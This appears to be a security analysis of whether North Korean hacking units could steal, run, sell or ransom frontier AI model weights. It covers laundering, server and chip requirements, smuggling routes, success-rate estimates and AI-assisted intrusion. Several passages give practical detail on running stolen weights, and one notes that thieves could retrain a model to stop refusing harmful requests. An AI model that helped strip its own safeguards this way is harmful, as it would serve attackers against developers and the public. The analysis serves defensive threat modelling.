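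To hide where the rest came from, the launderers kept moving it between wallets. By 2 November the tracing firm Elliptic had counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, Greig reports, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thinks the launderers used ordinary automation with some human oversight, rather than an AI agent. A Chainalysis investigator told Greig that each stage starts as soon as a wallet receives money, so somebody must have prepared the system before the theft.

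The launderers later sent more than $600 million through THORChain, which exchanges one cryptocurrency for another without checking who its customers are, though Elliptic says some of this may have passed through more than once. The FBI had asked the people who run THORChain's computers to block the thieves' addresses. Another $342 million went through a coinjoin, which combines coins from several sources in one transaction so that observers can't tell which came from where. The launderers then still need a broker who will pay cash for the coins. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Reuters the whole process could take months or years.

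Much of this skill may belong to Chinese launderers rather than to North Korea. Michael Barnhart of DTEX described a quick handover in which the launderers pay TraderTraitor a lump sum or a percentage and then bear the risk that the funds are frozen. Chainalysis' investigator, however, attributed the automation to TraderTraitor itself. If Barnhart is right, North Korea's main asset at this stage is a network of Chinese criminals willing to buy what it steals.

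Skill at laundering cryptocurrency would be of little help to someone who had stolen a model, unless they sold it or demanded a ransom and took payment in cryptocurrency. Nobody can freeze or recall a copy of the weights, and no public ledger records where it goes, so the thief would not need 12,000 wallets to hide its movements. But weights cannot be used to pay for fuel or machine parts, and knowing how to launder money does not help a thief use the model.

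### What a stolen model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, whoever holds the weights has to load them into the memory of AI chips. Chips with 80 GB of memory each usually come eight to a server, giving it 640 GB in total. A model with 1 TB (1,000 GB) of weights would therefore need two such servers, whose combined 1,280 GB would leave 280 GB free.

The model needs some of that space to store intermediate results for all the text in each conversation. The amount varies widely between models. If a long session took 4 GB, two servers could handle about 70 such sessions at once, which would be plenty for a hacking unit but far too few for a company with millions of customers.

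Servers of this kind have typically sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. The table uses a price of $500,000 each to allow for part of a smuggler's markup.

| Size of the weights | Servers needed | Memory left over | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB | 1 | 140 GB | $0.5 million |
| 1 TB | 2 | 280 GB | $1 million |
| 3 TB | 5 | 200 GB | $2.5 million |

The unfrozen part of the Binance haul would pay for the two servers about 3,450 times over. North Korea could easily afford them even if smugglers charged ten times the assumed price. In three months, the much cruder HexagonalRodent group logged wallets holding up to $12 million, which would also have been enough to buy the servers at the assumed price.

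The chips matter for speed as well as space. A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read all the weights the model uses. If the model uses the whole terabyte, a server with ordinary memory that reads 500 GB a second needs two seconds per token. Sixteen AI chips that each read 2 TB a second could in principle do it in about 0.03 seconds. However, many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters, so the slower server might manage 15 tokens a second for a single user. A shortage of AI chips would therefore slow such a model and limit how many people could use it, but might not stop its holder from running it.

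The thieves would also need software to run the model. Free programs can run published models across several servers, but a secret model may have an unusual design, and the weights alone don't fully specify how its parts fit together. The thieves would need the developer's program for running it, or engineers who could work out the design. A developer shouldn't count on this for much protection, because the program also has to be on the inference servers and is far smaller than the weights.

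Running a finished model takes far fewer people than training one. A handful of engineers with experience running large models on linked servers could probably do it. North Korea has thousands of trained software developers, but this experience is harder to get in a country with few AI chips.

### Kimsuky's local models

The best public evidence of what North Korean hackers can do with models on their own machines concerns Kimsuky, the intelligence-gathering group. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians published an analysis of logs from servers that Kimsuky had used to control and test malware, manage stolen data and study AI.

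Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running language models on one's own computer. The two key files that Ollama creates when it first starts were present, so someone had run it as well as downloaded it. In GPT4All, the hackers had set up a database for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question.

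Genians thinks Kimsuky could use this to find valuable information in large amounts of stolen material. That would be useful to North Korea, whose hackers took a terabyte of documents from South Korea's courts. Kimsuky had also collected speech recognition software, which could turn stolen recordings into searchable text, and code libraries for building AI agents and running models on graphics chips.

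None of this amounted to training a model. Genians found neither the large datasets that training requires nor the files it would have produced. The hackers' saved reading was fairly basic and included a Korean introduction to machine learning in C#, a common programming language. They also still used ChatGPT. One of them wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software, translated it with Google and pasted the English into ChatGPT.

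The group's later work looks hasty. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* examines attacks from 11 to 19 August, in which the hackers sent victims malicious files that opened a harmless-looking document as a distraction. They had made some of these documents with opencode, an AI coding agent. The 29 documents Genians collected were 11 documents reused under different names, and some still contained the placeholder "(temporary value)".

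Installing Ollama on one computer is easy, so these findings are weak evidence that North Korea could run a terabyte model across several servers. But Genians saw only one group's machines, and a hacking team's test servers are unlikely to show what the country's best AI engineers can do. The findings are better evidence of motive because, as Genians points out, a local model keeps the hackers' questions away from outside companies, which is attractive to a state group.

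North Korea has some of the skill needed to run a stolen model, since Kimsuky has installed and used models on its own machines. That skill is untested at the scale of a frontier model.

### How the chips might arrive

North Korea has obtained some Nvidia hardware despite American export rules, but the reported example is far too weak to run a large model. Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* describes a late 2025 report by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy. According to the report, North Korean researchers had used a graphics card that Patrick calls the GeForce RTX 2700. Nvidia has never sold a card of that name, so this is probably a misprint for the RTX 2070, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory. It would take 125 of these cards just to hold 1 TB of weights.

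The researchers were working on facial recognition, tracking moving objects and speech synthesis. They were also trying to make their programs run well on limited computers, which is consistent with a shortage of chips. But North Korea's military or intelligence laboratories could have better hardware, and they would have little reason to publish anything about it.

More powerful chips have reached buyers in China despite the restrictions. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) reports that procurement records show a university with close ties to military research acquiring restricted H200 chips. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so one server with eight of them would have just enough memory to hold the 1 TB model. The trade is large, and *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026)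 covers how Chinese firms get around the rules.

Neither case involves North Korea, so any route from these buyers to Pyongyang is an inference. It is plausible because the thieves need only eight or sixteen chips from a trade worth billions, and they already have workers and criminal partners in China. North Korean operatives could also leave the servers in China and use them remotely from Pyongyang, though the Chinese authorities might then find out about the model and want a copy.

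Renting chips from a cloud company would avoid the need to smuggle them. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost about $420,000 a year. But the thieves would have to get past the company's customer checks and put the stolen weights on its machines, where an investigation could find them.

### What the thieves would gain

The most obvious use for stolen weights is hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have banned or blocked North Korean users, but nobody could cut those users off from a model running on North Korea's own servers or read what they asked it. They could also train the model further so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, which takes much less computing power than training a new model.

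If a stolen model improved North Korea's hacking even slightly, it could pay for itself through larger cryptocurrency thefts. A 1% increase in the 2026 total of $7.4 billion would have added $74 million. But the thieves can already download capable models for free from developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so they would gain only from the stolen model's advantage over the best free one, which shrinks as free models improve. Unlike stolen bitcoin, which launderers can wait years to sell, a stolen model may be out of date within months.

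North Korea could also sell the weights or trade them to another state. Russia and China are the most likely partners. According to the South Korean institute that Patrick cites, cooperation among the three countries could speed up North Korea's practical use of AI. A trade for chips, fuel or weapons technology would suit a sanctioned country better than cash. This is speculation, since there is no public case of North Korea selling or bartering a model.

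A sale would be awkward to arrange. The buyer would want to run the model before paying, and could then keep a copy. The buyer also couldn't know whether North Korea had sold the same file to others. China has strong AI developers and some of the world's best state hackers, so it might prefer to steal the weights itself. Russia might have more to gain from buying them.

North Korean IT workers have tried to extort employers by threatening to publish the companies' source code. A threat to publish a frontier model's weights would frighten its developer much more, and possibly the American government too. But the developer could never confirm that the thieves had deleted their copies, and American sanctions forbid payments to North Korea. A threat would also reveal the theft and start an investigation, so thieves who wanted to use the model quietly would have good reason not to make one.

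For a regime that wants money, stealing coins looks like a better choice than stealing weights. The sum taken from Binance is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, and Redbord told Reuters that the thieves "don't have to get a lot off" to make it worthwhile. Coins also have a market price and established buyers, which weights lack.

If an attempt to steal weights cost as much as an attempt on an exchange but were only a quarter as likely to succeed, the weights would have to sell for four times the proceeds of a typical exchange theft to be as profitable. North Korea's average theft in 2026 was around $27 million without Binance and $185 million with it, so the price would be roughly $110 million or $740 million. The one-in-four ratio is a guess, and the price would be lower once the launderers' share of the stolen coins is counted. A state might well pay $110 million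 for a frontier model, but North Korea would have to find that buyer, while it can sell stolen coins to launderers it already knows.

The search for wallets in the Mastra attack fits this reasoning, though it may reflect the priorities of the unit involved more than those of the whole state. Kimsuky and Andariel collect secrets that have no market price, and the regime has kept funding that work throughout its years of robbing exchanges. If Kim Jong Un wanted a frontier model for its own sake, he could order one of those units to steal it while TraderTraitor went on stealing coins.

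## How much the record proves

Nobody outside North Korea could reliably estimate the chances that a unit ordered to steal a frontier model's weights would succeed. The public cases are a skewed sample. They include most of the big thefts that worked but few of the attempts that failed, and many of the victims were easy to rob, so the sample overstates the hackers' ability. But it also leaves out data thefts that nobody has noticed, which would be evidence of greater ability.

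### One theft and 57 foiled attempts

A large cryptocurrency theft becomes public quickly because anyone can see the coins move, but usually only the hackers and the company's security team know about a failed attempt. The 100 incidents that TRM Labs counts since 2017 are all thefts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

Binance, unusually, has published a count of the North Korean attempts it stopped, reporting 57 in 2026. Greig reports that they involved fake job interviews, malware disguised as developer tools, compromised browser extensions and malicious video-call software. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Reuters that Binance was "just getting barraged".

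The 1.7% success rate implied by one success and 57 failures is unreliable because Binance has not explained what it counts as an attempt. One message to one engineer might count the same as a month of interviews. The Straits Times describes the 57 failed attempts as "suspected" North Korean threats, so other hackers may have been behind some of them. If several North Korean units made the rest, TraderTraitor's own success rate could be much higher than 1.7%.

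The June intrusion is also hard to classify. Binance caught it, so it may be one of the 57, but what the hackers learned about the wallet team may have helped the robbery succeed.

The count also leaves out any intrusions Binance did not detect. Its security tools missed the September malware, and the hackers removed traces of how they had got in. Other intruders could have entered the same way, found nothing worth taking and left without being counted as either a theft or a foiled attempt.

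Even if all 58 attempts were alike and independent, one success is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success per attempt runs from about 0.04% to 9%.

Hackers can also be likely to get in eventually even if each attempt will probably fail. If one attempt in 58 succeeds, they have a 64% chance of at least one success in 58 attempts and an 80% chance in 93. A developer that stops 98% of attacks on its staff should therefore still expect one to succeed if the attacks continue.

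The published accounts may also exaggerate the hackers' skill. Binance looks better if the thieves who took $6.3 billion from it were highly skilled, and it has stressed how sophisticated they were. *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the company has since hired Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security. Most other detailed accounts of North Korean operations come from security firms, which sell protection against such attacks.

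### Easy victims and separate units

Thieves who only want money can pick whichever rich victim looks weakest. Bangladesh Bank and South Korea's courts, for example, barely monitored their networks. Stealing from many such victims is weak evidence of how North Korea's hackers would do against a well-defended one.

An overall success rate can greatly overstate the risk to a well-defended target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hackers make 90 attempts on poorly defended companies, each with a 30% chance of success, and 10 on well-defended ones, each with a 2% chance. On average, they would succeed about 27 times in 100. Someone who knew only that overall rate would overestimate the hackers' chance against a well-defended company by a factor of more than 13.

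Binance is the best counterexample, because it knew North Korean hackers were targeting it and had stopped them many times. A thief who wants frontier weights also has only a few developers to choose from, so there may be no poorly defended one. But the thief can still choose which copy to steal. If a partner's cloud or a new data centre has weaker security than the developer's main site, the thief will go there, and the main site's defences will not matter much.

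The hackers' skills are also spread across different units. TraderTraitor has stolen from cryptocurrency exchanges, Andariel has copied files from defence companies, and Kimsuky has run AI models on its own computers. Combining these skills would make a stronger team than any investigators have described. North Korea could assemble one, since its units share people and tools, but Expel saw no sign that HexagonalRodent had taken even the simpler step of passing its access to engineers' infected computers to another unit.

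### Thefts that leave the original in place

An exchange soon notices when its money is stolen, but a developer may notice late or never that someone has copied its weights, because the originals are still there.

A recent case at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, shows how slowly the facts can emerge. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026. The table combines the company's disclosures, reported in 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), with a customer's timeline from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

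| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has misused its internal credentials |
| 9 October | It announces that the intruders reached stored secrets, with no sign that they reached account or model data |
| 24 October | Intruders reach its development machines through an outside cloud provider, and it detects them the same day |
| 2 November | It tells Notion that they accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be test data |
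| 6 November | It tells Notion that they may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | It confirms which data they accessed, including customers' conversations with Notion's AI |
| 9 November | It discloses that, for a few customers, the breach also affected unfinished models |

Fireworks had therefore known about the first intrusion for more than a month before it announced that model files were involved. Its announcement referred to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

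The case falls well short of a theft of frontier weights. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers and were probably custom versions of models that anyone can download, since companies such as Notion used Fireworks to run such versions. Fireworks blames the first intrusion on criminals who wanted money, and nobody has publicly linked either intrusion to North Korea.

Monitoring can still miss an attacker who has valid credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read driving licence data in a cloud environment that Uber, a customer, had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off.

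The leaks of leading models that RAND counted came to light because the models appeared in public, but a state could keep its copy secret. The lack of any report of such a theft is reassuring only to the extent that these thefts tend to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 10% chance that a state has already copied a current frontier model. If 90% of such thefts would have come to light by now, hearing of none should reduce the estimate to about 1%. If only 20% would have, Bayes' rule gives (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9), or about 8%, which is little changed from 10%. These percentages are invented, but many of RAND's national security experts thought that the great majority of the most serious state operations never become public, which would make the 20% figure closer to the truth.

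### Three chances multiplied

The next figures, also invented, show how the chances at each stage combine. Suppose hackers who target one developer have a 0.8 chance of entering its network. Once inside, they have a 0.3 chance of reaching the weights, and if they reach them, a 0.2 chance of copying them out undetected. The chance that one campaign succeeds is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%. Over ten independent campaigns, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^10, or about 39%.

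North Korea's past operations are good evidence mainly about the first of these numbers. Its hackers have entered many companies through employees and suppliers, so 0.8 is a reasonable guess for a campaign of repeated attempts. The thefts from Bybit and Binance are some evidence about the second number, though neither required the hackers to open a guarded file. There is almost no evidence about the third, because the victims of the large data thefts did little monitoring.

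The table changes one number at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Change | One campaign | Ten independent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 39% |
| Chance of entering is 0.6 | 3.6% | 31% |
| Chance of entering is 1 | 6% | 46% |
| Chance of reaching the weights is 0.1 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance of reaching the weights is 0.6 | 9.6% | 64% |
| Chance of copying them unseen is 0.02 | 0.48% | 5% |
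| Chance of copying them unseen is 0.6 | 14.4% | 79% |

Even if the hackers were certain to get in, the estimate for ten campaigns would rise only from 39% to 46%. Across plausible guesses about the copying stage, it ranges from 5% to 79%. Another huge exchange robbery would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. A realistic test in which hired attackers tried to get a large dummy file out of a developer's network would narrow it much more.

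The 39% figure also depends on the ten campaigns being independent. Campaigns against the same developer are not, because they face the same defences. Suppose the 0.2 means that one developer in five has an unmonitored route out of its network, and that thieves who reach the weights always get them out at those developers and never at the others. A single campaign against a randomly chosen developer still has a 4.8% chance of success. But ten campaigns against that developer have only about a 19% chance of at least one success (0.2 × (1 − 0.76^10), where 0.76 is the chance that a campaign fails to reach the weights). Further campaigns against the same developer can't raise the chance above 20%, because there is an 80% chance that it has no unmonitored route.

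Hackers and defenders also learn from each attempt, as the hackers did from the June intrusion at Binance. A developer that catches an intruder can search its other machines for the same malware and close the route the intruder used. Binance was still robbed, but what it learned from the 57 foiled attempts against it may have helped it prevent an earlier robbery.

Ten campaigns would be more independent if they were spread over several developers, but not completely independent. The few frontier developers use some of the same cloud companies and software, so a weakness in a shared provider or program could expose several of them at once.

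### What AI has changed

Some of the best evidence is old. The theft from Bangladesh Bank was ten years ago, and the known theft from South Korea's courts ended in February 2023. North Korea's hackers have since adopted AI, so they may be more capable now than they were during those thefts.

Microsoft published *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) a few hours before the Binance theft. The study ranks North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI use, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). TraderTraitor and the IT workers whom Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet are at the highest stage, meaning that they use AI throughout their work. Andariel is one stage below the top and Kimsuky is two below it. No group is still at the lowest stage, where hackers are only experimenting with AI.

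In one week in June 2026, TraderTraitor posed as recruiters for three fake companies, supporting each pretense with websites, social media profiles and knowledge of the industry. One of the companies imitated an AI-powered blockchain intelligence firm, and its supposed recruiters approached people who worked in AI, among other fields. The group was therefore already talking to the kind of people who could lead it to model weights, though this does not mean that it wanted them.

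Andariel used AI to work faster too. Microsoft found more than 100 files that the group had made in August and September to trick particular victims, producing dozens at a time within minutes. Sapphire Sleet, which overlaps with UNC1069, probably used AI in an attack on Rust software in August, and the malware in that attack was much better than the group's earlier tools.

Andariel and another group, Pearl Sleet, have also started using ARTEX, an open-source AI program for testing whether intruders can break into a network. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and its AI agents plan and carry out attacks, according to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*. Some of the state hackers who use it have gone from a first probe to high-level access within minutes. Microsoft stressed that the program introduces no new attack techniques. The North Koreans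 adopted it in about three months, so they will probably adopt the next such tool quickly too.

People still direct the North Korean operations. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) similarly argues that AI mostly helps hackers do familiar things faster, while humans choose the targets and goals.

In the three-number illustration, AI would mainly increase the number of campaigns and the already high chance of entering. Twenty independent campaigns would have a 63% chance of at least one success, up from 39% for ten. But if success depends on whether the developer has an unmonitored route, doubling the number of campaigns only raises the chance from 19% to almost 20%. Tools like ARTEX might also help hackers reach the weights. These tools can't speed up the transfer of a terabyte over a connection limited to 10 Mbit/s, though a capable model might help a thief find a route without that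 limit.

Defenders have AI too. Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report (2026) describes how AI speeds up both attack and defence and has cut the security cycle from days to minutes. Binance is expanding its use of AI to spot unusual behaviour by accounts and machines. Such a system might have noticed the hackers preparing the theft when they logged in to one engineer's computer and used another engineer's credential.

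Frontier developers have an advantage over most companies because they can use their strongest models to find flaws in their own systems before outsiders have access to those models. But the AI agents their staff use can also help an intruder, as North Korean hackers showed when they altered victims' Claude Code settings. If an intruder can gain high-level access within minutes, a response that takes an hour comes too late to prevent that step, though it could still stop a copy that takes nine days.

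North Korean hackers are therefore probably better at breaking into companies now than most of the published cases suggest. The evidence that AI has made them better at getting model weights out of a company's network is much weaker.

### How seriously to take the threat

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence and other security services, takes North Korea very seriously as a danger to AI developers in its essay *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. The unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 prompted the essay. People outside Anthropic reached the model through a contractor's employee on the day it was announced, after guessing its web address from the names of earlier models.

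Recorded Future argues that any limited release depends on outside companies, each with its own staff and security lapses. An intruder can get in by misusing a contractor's access, being hired under a false name or compromising a supplier. North Korea has experience with the last two. It also has an unusually direct motive, because cybercrime pays for its weapons programmes. A 20–30% gain in productivity would make its existing thefts much more profitable, so it does not need to win a race to build the best AI.

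Recorded Future does not explain how it arrived at 20–30%. If thefts grew in proportion, a gain of that size would have been worth about $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion in 2026, but only $220 million to $330 million without the Binance theft. The essay also describes the Bybit theft as months of patient targeting, but the published chronology covers 19 days, from the registration of a server to the theft. The hackers may have been choosing their victim for longer. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits when companies feel threatened, though that does not make its argument wrong.

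The bigger problem is that the essay is about access to models, not theft of their weights. Recorded Future writes that North Korea does not need Mythos in particular, because any comparable model would do. In that case, North Korea has little reason to spend a year trying to steal a terabyte from a guarded network when it could use a free model or a stolen account. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an existing black market in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day.

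A sceptic can accept most of Recorded Future's argument and still doubt that North Korea will try to steal model weights. On this view, North Korean hackers look for money where defences are weak, and a frontier developer's weights are well guarded and hard to sell.

North Korea's hackers seem to have motives other than money. Kimsuky and Andariel have spent years stealing military and technical secrets, and the attack on Sony Pictures did not depend on a payout. A stolen account for an AI model is a poor substitute for the weights if the user wants secrecy, because the developer can still read the questions.

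The sceptics are probably right that North Korea would rather steal cryptocurrency than model weights today. But that preference is a poor basis for a developer's security plans, because Kim could change it with one order. A developer that waited for signs of a change would have little time to prepare. Anthropic's target date for better physical security at its new data centres, for example, is July 2027.
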